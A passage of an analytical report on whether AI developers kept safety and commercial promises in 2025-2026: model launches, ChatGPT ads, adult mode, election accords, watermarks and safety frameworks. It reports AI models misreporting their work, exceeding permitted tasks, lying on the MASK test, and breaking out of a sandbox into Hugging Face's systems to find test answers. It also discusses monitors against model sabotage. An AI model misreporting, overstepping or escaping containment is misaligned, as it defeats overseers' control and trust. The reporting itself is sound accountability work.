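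OpenAI also reported in the August update that, in long conversations with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. Live trials showed no increase in undesirable responses, so OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy afterwards. The decision somewhat resembles the one in April 2025, when favourable results from users also outweighed a warning. But the 2026 trials are much better evidence of safety, because they measured harmful responses rather than whether people liked the model. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult. The decision was defensible, but OpenAI's promise to block launches evidently allows it to release a model that did worse on a safety test than its predecessor.

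OpenAI made a different trade-off on 29 October, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free and Go plans, to be briefer and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, Infobae reported, although it still made fewer than the August model. Its score on a mental health benchmark fell from 51.7 to 48.7, with a standard error of about one point. OpenAI published no comparison showing how much the flattery had declined. The company had listed hallucination among the problems that could block a launch, so in practice it seems to weigh these problems against one another.

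Outside evidence suggests the overall trend is still good. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence, according to Digital Trends. OpenAI reports that its newer models follow its policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the strongest evidence that a model's behaviour can now block a launch, although the concern was not flattery. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes misdescribed what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, so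 it is fairly clear that it would have done so without these concerns.

It is less clear that the 2025 promise was responsible. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had broken into several outside systems, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Business customers also dislike agents that misreport their work, whereas many consumers enjoy flattery. OpenAI's willingness to block a deceptive agent is therefore only modest evidence that it would block a flattering model.

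OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

### The erotic "adult mode"

In August 2025, Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted ways to boost growth such as adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. Two months later, he announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's "elected moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. OpenAI planned to ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, but announced the product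 before it had their answer.

OpenAI first planned to launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025. Then Altman declared a code red and told staff to concentrate on the core of ChatGPT, and the launch moved to early 2026, according to Shrivastava in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. In January, advisers warned that the mode could encourage unhealthy emotional attachment and that minors might get access to it, as Telepolis reported in *ChatGPT dla dorosłych ze szczegółami. Część osób będzie zawiedziona*. At the end of that month, OpenAI still said publicly that it was making progress towards a version for adults.

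OpenAI postponed the launch again in early March, this time to work on things that more users wanted. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson who listed personality improvements and making ChatGPT more proactive, both of which could also make people more attached to it. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the mode indefinitely and told the Financial Times that it would first do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

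OpenAI had several other reasons to shelve it:

- *Investors.* Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).
- *Technical difficulty.* OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers trained them on such content, the models also produced scenes of illegal acts that were hard to filter out.
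- *Age checks.* The system that estimates users' ages was wrong in about 10% of cases, and at one point in 12%. If it was wrong equally often about the 100 million or so under-18s who use ChatGPT each week, roughly 10 million of them could have passed as adults.
- *Business strategy.* OpenAI was moving towards products for companies and away from what it called "side quests", as Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, reported. It closed its video app, Sora, in the same week.

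Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that staff also objected, out of concern about unhealthy attachment and about minors. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, spoke out against the mode. OpenAI later fired her but said the reason was a sex discrimination allegation, which she denies, and not her opposition. If staff believed she was fired for her opposition, the dismissal would have discouraged others from objecting.

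None of the reports identifies who made the final decision. It is also unclear whether the advisers' warning changed it, because OpenAI kept working on the mode for about two months afterward. If emotional dependence had been the only concern, the company might have launched the mode with a few extra safeguards. Without that concern, the mode would still have been hard to build, might still have reached children, and would have interested investors little. OpenAI would probably have delayed it in either case, though perhaps not indefinitely.

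The investors' objection was only partly commercial, however. They feared for OpenAI's reputation because people had already linked ChatGPT to harm, and at least eight lawsuits alleged that it had contributed to users' deaths. Safety concerns can affect a company through its investors even if its executives don't share them.

OpenAI deserves some credit, since it gave up a product that its chief executive had announced, and in September 2026 there was still no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). But holding back required little sacrifice, because the product had a small upside and large legal risks, and OpenAI has never promised not to launch it. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do with a feature that fostered dependence and earned a lot of money.

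### Companion characters at Replika and xAI

OpenAI had faced a similar decision in 2020, when it rented its language model to Replika, an app whose users created AI friends and often fell in love with them. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing advice about suicide and eating disorders. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that she and some colleagues thought the arrangement was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to choose.

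OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. The report doesn't say who made the decision or which company ended the relationship. Still, OpenAI gave up paying customers by imposing the ban, and would have had little reason to do so without the staff's concerns. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But OpenAI had less to lose then, because it didn't yet have a mass-market chatbot or a goal for daily users.

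xAI made the opposite choice. It offers companion characters in Grok, and it allowed erotic conversations while OpenAI was still postponing its own. The best-documented objections to Grok's sexual features came from outside the company and concerned images. Users had been getting Grok to "digitally undress" photographs of real people, most of them women, and researchers reported cases involving people who appeared to be minors, according to Shrivastava. Thubron reports that xAI changed the product after threats of legal action and bans in some regions. xAI would probably have kept the image feature as it was without this pressure. Undressing a stranger's photograph creates an obvious victim who can complain, whereas a person who has become dependent on a companion may defend it, as many users of GPT-4o did.

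## Promises about advertising, elections and synthetic media

OpenAI gave up little by shelving adult mode. Its promises about advertising are a harder test, because keeping them means forgoing more revenue as its advertising business grows. AI developers have also made promises about election campaigns and about fake text, images and video. Some of these began to require sacrifices only after the companies made them.

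### Advertisements in ChatGPT

In 2024, Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI, according to Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. He once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling", according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT search* reported that by 2025 he was open to "tasteful" advertising, with OpenAI taking a fee on purchases made through ChatGPT but not selling better placement in its results. None of these remarks was a promise, and even calling advertising a "last resort" left it open as an option.

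In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, OpenAI promised to label ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and to put users' trust before revenue. On 9 February it began testing ads on American adults who used the free version or the Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) added that ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", and that people on the free version could opt out of ads if they accepted fewer messages a day.

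By October, ChatGPT carried ads in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had advertised on it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The table compares the limits on ads in February with those in late November, which come mostly from OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026).

| Subject | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about health | No ads | No ads if the user discloses a sensitive condition of their own, a relative's or a close friend's; ads possible in other medical conversations |
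| Legal and financial advice | No ads near "regulated topics" | Ads possible, except in cases such as urgent legal jeopardy or serious hardship |
| Politics | No ads near political topics | No political ads, and no ads near campaigning or political persuasion |
| Choice of audience | Topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to ads | Also advertisers' own lists of email addresses and phone numbers |
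| Position | Below the answer | Also beside images that ChatGPT is generating |

OpenAI never promised to keep the February limits permanently. It attached the rule about health and politics to the test, and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. In April, two months into the test, it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, but the launch post still carried the original wording after an update in August. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the rules had by then changed four times since March. OpenAI had barred all healthcare ads in its early testing, but in November an arm of the medical website WebMD began offering ChatGPT ads to hospitals, as AdExchanger's *Healthcare Ads Are Coming To ChatGPT* reported.

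Targeting has also become more precise. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reported that advertisers can reach particular people by email address, phone number or phone identifier. An advertiser needs a list with more than 25,000 matches and can't see which users matched, according to The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей, которые загружают рекламодатели*. That minimum arguably satisfies OpenAI's February promise to prevent narrow targeting. However, people who turn off personalisation still see ads matched to their current conversation.

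The promise to keep conversations private from advertisers has held up better, even though advertisers would like to know which prompts their ads appear beside. Google tells its advertisers roughly what people were looking for in some AI searches. OpenAI's Vijaye Raji told Adweek that advertisers should not expect similar reports from OpenAI, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. OpenAI is probably giving up some revenue, but it might withhold prompts even without the promise, because a leak of private conversations would drive users away. The promise also covers only advertisers, and The Insider reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations.

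### Whether ads influence the answers

OpenAI's most important promise about manipulation, that ads don't affect what ChatGPT tells people, is difficult to check. In a study described in HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026), researchers gave 12 models the same medical cases with and without a labelled drug ad just before the case. The models selected the advertised drug 48% of the time with the ad and 35% without it, and mentioned the ad's influence in only 30% of responses. The ads did not make the models recommend treatments that lacked evidence, so a doctor reading one answer would have little reason to suspect that an ad had influenced it.

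A company can avoid this by never showing the ad to the model that writes the answer. OpenAI's ad system uses an agent to turn the conversation into a search query, then finds matching ads and holds an auction among them. But users can also ask ChatGPT about an ad, and OpenAI says later chats can refer back to that conversation if the relevant setting is on. An ad could therefore reach the model through its memory. The study gives a reason to test this route, but it doesn't show that the route has affected any ChatGPT answers.

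OpenAI has weakened a related promise about product recommendations. Its *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* used to say these were selected independently and not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". In November, OpenAI removed that assurance and kept only the statement that product results are not ads, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For*. The change doesn't prove that partners can influence the results. But if they did, their influence would matter more to a shopper than a labelled ad, because the recommendation would look like ChatGPT's own opinion.

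From January, the EU will require OpenAI to publish a year's worth of ads, along with each ad's advertiser, targeting criteria and reach, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT mostrará publicidad al crear imágenes* (2026). These records should show whether any ads were targeted unusually narrowly, but not whether an ad changed one of ChatGPT's answers.

### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, who had worked for two years on OpenAI's pricing and early safety policies, resigned on the day the ad test began. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, she wrote that ads are not immoral and that the first ones would probably follow OpenAI's principles. She expected later versions to break those principles, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

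Hitzig notes that people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She thinks ads based on these confidences could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect. Her precedent is Facebook, which let users vote on policy changes but later abolished the votes. It also marketed privacy changes as giving users more control when, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, they did the opposite.

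OpenAI's main reply is that ads pay for access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported Altman saying that they bring AI to people who can't afford a subscription. This is a serious argument, since only about a tenth of ChatGPT's users pay. But ads supplied only about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue in August, so for now paying customers and investors must be covering most of the cost of the free version.

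Hitzig rejects the choice between running ads and excluding people who cannot pay. She suggests that businesses that use AI for work employees once did could pay a surcharge to subsidise everyone else, much as American telecoms companies pay into a fund for rural service. She also suggests keeping the ads but giving a board of experts and users binding authority over the use of conversations. Her third proposal is a cooperative that would control users' data on their behalf. A surcharge would put OpenAI at a disadvantage unless its rivals had to charge one too. A board with binding authority might stop OpenAI from loosening its rules as quickly as it did in April.

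Hitzig has been partly right so far. OpenAI loosened its outer limits within months, each time allowing more advertising, but there is no good evidence that it has let ads influence answers. Keeping that promise hasn't required OpenAI to give up much revenue, but its way of charging advertisers is likely to change that. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns now use bids based on clicks or optimised for outcomes. If OpenAI earns more whenever a user clicks or buys, it can make money from answers that make users keener to buy. The company also plans "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, which could make it harder to keep ads and answers separate.

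### Anthropic's promise to carry no ads

Anthropic advertised its opposite policy during the Super Bowl in February 2026, with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Its commercials showed ads interrupting private conversations with an AI. Altman replied that OpenAI would obviously never run ads in the way the commercials showed.

Hitzig noted that the promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Claude has far fewer users and a different source of revenue. A rough calculation supports her. OpenAI was earning about $1 billion a year from ads with a billion weekly users, about a dollar per user. If Claude had 100 million users who might see ads, and Anthropic earned as much from each, it would make $100 million a year from ads. Anthropic took in $17 billion last quarter, so at that rate it would give up less than 0.2% of its revenue.

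Anthropic's promise to avoid ads may make it money by attracting customers who dislike them. Anthropic would therefore probably have avoided ads for now without the promise. That could change if shareholders pressed it to earn more from free users. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said it would be transparent about its reasons if it ever had to revisit it, so it could drop the policy fairly easily by explaining why.

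### Bans on political campaigning

OpenAI's 2023 rules barred people from using its models to produce campaign material in bulk or aimed at particular groups of voters. That August, ChatGPT wrote a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump when the Washington Post asked for one. In January 2024, OpenAI announced that developers could not build applications for campaigning or lobbying. It soon suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting him. OpenAI therefore enforced the ban against a paying customer, although the customer was small and was attracting bad publicity.

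Anthropic had a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. The change was defensible because the old rule also covered ordinary political writing, such as a student's speech for a mock election. But the change also widened what Anthropic could sell just as the midterm campaign was beginning.

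These bans do little to change how the models behave, since the models Chen and colleagues tested almost never refused to argue a political side. Enforcement therefore depends on companies noticing which customers are campaigns, and a campaign that loses its account can switch to a freely downloadable model. Bans by some developers have not kept campaigns from using AI. During the midterms, for example, a Democratic firm sent more than 3 million AI-driven texts.

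### The Munich accord and the 2026 midterms

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, twenty companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. The accord covers realistic AI-generated audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or election officials, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. The companies promised to assess their models for this risk and to be open about their policies, but they promised only to seek to detect such content on their platforms and respond to it appropriately.

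The accord doesn't cover text, so a chatbot could give voters false information without its developer breaching the accord. In August 2024, for example, five American secretaries of state complained that Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, had wrongly told people that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states. After this public pressure, X had Grok direct people with election questions to an official voting site, which the accord didn't require.

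Shortly after companies signed the accord, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested four image generators and found that they produced misleading election images in 41% of attempts. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every request for a picture of a candidate but produced some scenes of supposed election fraud, such as ballots in a bin. Midjourney, which had not signed the accord, had the highest rate of misleading images, at 65%. Later that year, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of leading candidates and President Biden in the month before the US election. These refusals cost OpenAI little revenue, since few people pay for ChatGPT to make fake pictures of politicians.

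The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, reviewed the accord a year after it was signed. It found that companies had reported some useful steps, but it was hard to tell how well they had kept their promises without required reporting or outside checks. The accord was written for the 2024 elections, so it did not bind its signatories during the 2026 midterms.

OpenAI's clearest sacrifice in 2026 was to keep political ads out of ChatGPT. Its policy excludes ads for candidates and parties, ads about public policy, and even ads that encourage people to vote. AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, had projected $10.8 billion in spending for the midterms. A 1% share would have earned OpenAI over $100 million, about a tenth of its annualised ad revenue as of August. OpenAI deserves credit for keeping the promise as the forgone revenue grew. But political ads would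 have brought scrutiny and complaints, so OpenAI might have refused them even without the promise while its advertising business was new.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI first held back a model over concerns about misinformation in February 2019, before it had a product to sell. It had announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text in a plausible style, but worried that people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. It therefore released only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth the size of the largest, and planned to study the effects before releasing more.

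OpenAI released the next two versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released its own full model in November, writing that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that its detector caught about 95% of the model's text. A survey by researchers at Cornell University had also found that people considered the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's.

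OpenAI withheld work it would otherwise have published, although critics called the delay a publicity stunt. Its 2018 charter had said it expected safety concerns to reduce how much of its research it published, so the decision followed from an earlier commitment. The nine-month delay cost it little money, however, because it planned to give the model away. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and charged for access. This let it watch for misuse and also protected a new business, so being cautious did not require it to give up income.

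### The text watermark

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. When several words would do equally well, a secret key determines which ones become slightly more likely. Someone with the key can recognise the pattern over a few hundred words, but not from a single word.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT's text by 2023 but had not released it. The tool was reportedly 99.9% effective on long enough passages, but in a survey OpenAI commissioned, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if it watermarked text and a rival did not. According to DCNews' *OpenAI anunță că ChatGPT va marca invizibil textele pe care le generează*, fear of losing users to rivals was part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI also worried that people could remove the mark and that it might stigmatise non-native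 English speakers who relied on AI to write. OpenAI's voluntary pledge to the White House covered only sound and images, so the company broke no promise by withholding the watermark.

The survey measured what people said they would do, and later evidence suggests the loss might have been smaller. Google tested its own watermark, SynthID, on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and reported in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked text about equally. Google has since built SynthID into Gemini and published the text version for others to use, according to InfoQ (2026). But Gemini's users could not see the mark, and people who know their text is marked may react differently.

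In August 2026, the EU's AI Act began to require companies to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine. Anthropic announced that it would watermark text from future Claude models, citing compliance with the act in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). It applied the mark worldwide because it had no reliable way to limit it by region, according to Srugim's *כתבתם עם AI?*. Shah's *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions* (2026) reported that some customers posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions, including $100-a-month plans. Within days of the announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet seen a statistically significant rise in cancellations. That was early, and rivals faced the same law, so this doesn't settle what would have happened if OpenAI had acted alone in 2023.

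OpenAI was slower. In August, it was still mainly marking images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). It announced a text watermark in October, and its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also cites compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI limited the watermark in ChatGPT to the EU. Business customers elsewhere can switch it on, according to Sharma's *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (2026). OpenAI's own tests support its earlier worry about removal. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced the detection rate from about 92% to 66%.

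OpenAI withheld its text watermark for about three years while releasing it was voluntary, then announced it about two months after the law took effect. The law made refusing more expensive. It also reduced the risk of losing users by complying, because competitors in Europe could no longer attract them by leaving text unmarked.

### The Sora video app

OpenAI first showed Sora, a model that makes video from written descriptions, in February 2024. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said the next month that OpenAI would not release anything it wasn't confident about when it came to elections. OpenAI released Sora in December, a month after the US election. Concern about elections may have delayed the launch, but OpenAI also said it needed more computing power to serve users.

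In September 2025, OpenAI launched a separate Sora app with a more capable model and a feed of short videos. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked Sora to make videos supporting 20 false claims. It produced videos for 16 of the claims, 11 on the first attempt, including one of an election official in Moldova destroying pro-Russian ballots. The videos carried a visible watermark, but NewsGuard found that free tools could remove it within minutes. Tighter filters would have blocked more of these videos, but also some satire and fiction, while OpenAI was trying to attract users to the app.

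Altman had made an unusually specific promise at the launch. If most users, looking back over six months, did not feel that Sora had improved their lives, OpenAI would make significant changes, or close the service if it couldn't fix the problem. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, almost six months later, but there is no sign that false videos or users' well-being drove the decision. Sora used a great deal of computing power for the revenue it earned, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI wanted those resources for robotics and software agents. OpenAI was willing to accept a large loss to close the app, since doing so also ended a deal with Disney, which had planned to invest $1 billion in the company.

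## Safety frameworks tested in other risk areas

Persuasion rules may have changed few releases because persuasion is hard to measure. The ability to carry out cyberattacks is easier to measure, since testers can check whether a model breaks into a test system. If safety frameworks rarely constrain releases over cyberattack risk either, better persuasion tests alone would probably not change many releases.

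In 2025 and 2026, critics accused xAI, OpenAI and Google of ignoring or bending their frameworks, and Anthropic removed the strictest part of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back models that were unusually good at hacking.

### xAI's limit on lying

In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. This limit was generous, but it was closer to a numerical rule against misleading people than anything in OpenAI's or Google's frameworks.

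Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which xAI released anyway. The company wrote that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". The card doesn't mention the 50% limit. It does say customers can use the model for general chat, which was xAI's stated reason for repeating most of its Grok 4 safety tests. xAI left out the tests for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy.

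In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher makes the case against xAI on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies. She argues that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent. This seems right, since a coding agent that lies about its work can do damage before anyone checks.

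xAI could have pointed to the end of its framework, which allows for releases whose benefits outweigh a bad benchmark result. That would make the release compatible with the framework as a whole, but it would also turn the limit into little more than advice. Another critic, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, considers MASK almost irrelevant to the risk of a catastrophe. If so, the release may have done little harm, but xAI had chosen a poor test for its only numerical limit on the risk of losing control.

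The limit also came too late to stop the launch easily. When xAI announced the model, the company said it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic". Developers were therefore already using it at about the time xAI published the limit, and complying would have meant withdrawing a product.

Two later models scored just under the limit. Grok 4 Fast scored 47% when it reasoned before answering, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, according to Gallagher. Perhaps xAI kept training these models until they passed, in which case the limit had some effect. But Grok 4 Fast scored 63% without reasoning, so any such training did not bring it under the limit in both modes.

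xAI kept the limit in December 2025, in the version of its framework that it wrote to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. By 30 June 2026 it was gone. The framework that xAI (2026) published on that date has no numerical limits and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment". Outsiders could spot the 2025 breach by comparing two numbers, which they can no longer do.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

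OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not sure the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

The High rating triggered safeguards against misuse that changed the product. OpenAI monitored conversations for signs of hacking and required people who often asked for risky techniques to verify their identity. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only about a quarter of the answers the monitor flagged were risky, so OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes obstruct legitimate customers. It might have added some of these safeguards anyway, to avoid embarrassment if criminals used its product, but the rating probably influenced how many it added and when.

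The dispute concerns separate safeguards against misalignment, meaning here a model working against its developer, for example by sabotaging research. The Preparedness Framework lists these safeguards as a requirement for large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not claim to have met that requirement. It checked the model's activity inside the company only after the fact, and acknowledged that this was not adequate protection. It argued that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

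The text gives OpenAI some support, because the framework's table says the danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But those words are in the column that describes the risk, and the column of required safeguards contains no such condition, so the critics' reading is more natural. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had also read the rule this way before the dispute, though with a "probably".

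Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to judge that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no robust test for this. Its system card reports that US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI had added safeguards because it was uncertain about the model's hacking ability, but it treated its uncertainty about autonomy as a reason to go ahead without them.

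The Midas Project alleged that the release broke SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company write its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have clarified the rule a week before the launch with almost no effort.

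### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer reasoning. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

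When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said it had also run further safety evaluations, and that these showed it could launch the model safely. The following week it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which it published a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that people had used it for seven days while Google cited the tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

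Her inference is plausible but unproven, since a model can also score better by reasoning for longer. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise to test but failed to publish the results. Google would have lost very little by waiting a week for the model card, so the case looks more like careless documentation than a choice of profit over safety.

In April, Google added a procedure for deciding whether a new version of a model has gained significant capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This should make it harder to overlook a jump like Deep Think's, although Google still makes the decision itself.

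### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include an unusually strong promise to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability and the company could not provide matching safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this promise in the third version of the policy.

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could backfire. In a passage of its policy quoted by Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it warns that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In June, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development, which fits its view that pausing works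 only if everyone does it.

This argument is reasonable if having Anthropic at the frontier makes the whole industry more careful. But Anthropic also had competitors when it first made the promise. The main change by 2026 was that keeping the promise had become more expensive as the company's revenue grew.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while rivals kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

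His account suggests that a company can escape a promise without breaking it or rewriting it (which cost 50 and 5 in the earlier example). If the tests are ambiguous, the company can conclude that its model is just below the threshold, which costs almost nothing and is hard for outsiders to dispute. A severe rule can therefore constrain a company less than a mild one if the company judges its own models. This doesn't require dishonesty, because a tired team with two defensible readings of a result will tend to prefer the one that lets the company proceed.

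Karnofsky was defending the new policy, so he had a motive to stress the old one's faults. But his admission is more believable because it is awkward for a company that still evaluates its own models.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher also objects to how Anthropic complies with SB 53. The separate framework it published for regulators just before the law took effect sets out risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic can therefore change its more detailed policy without breaking the law.

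Anthropic could have relieved the pressure that Karnofsky described without dropping the pause, by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. It has adopted part of this approach by promising to publish risk reports and, under certain conditions, to seek outside review of them. It is unclear whether the old policy would have stopped any of the models that Anthropic has released since February.

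### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and released a safer version in June 2026. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

Semafor compared OpenAI's later caution with the Mythos restrictions, but neither it nor Axios reports how long Anthropic withheld the full model, what revenue it lost, or which rule, if any, required it to wait. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause four months before the June release, so that commitment can't explain Anthropic's caution, though other parts of the policy might.

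Anthropic also had other reasons to be careful. A bank robbed with the help of Mythos could have sued the company, and regulators were already scrutinizing the model. Restricting access can suit a company that is short of computing power or wants to sell to a few large customers first. The episode shows that Anthropic was willing to hold back a model, but it is weak evidence that a published commitment was the reason.

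### OpenAI's pause and the Astra finding

OpenAI's restraint in the summer of 2026 is much better documented. It began with an accident in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke out of a locked test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them.

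On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service in which its models ran code during training, and later restored it with restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and later clarified that the pause followed the break-in. By 18 August, OpenAI had also found that Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

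The Astra finding led to further restrictions, which OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| What OpenAI held back | For how long |
|---|---|
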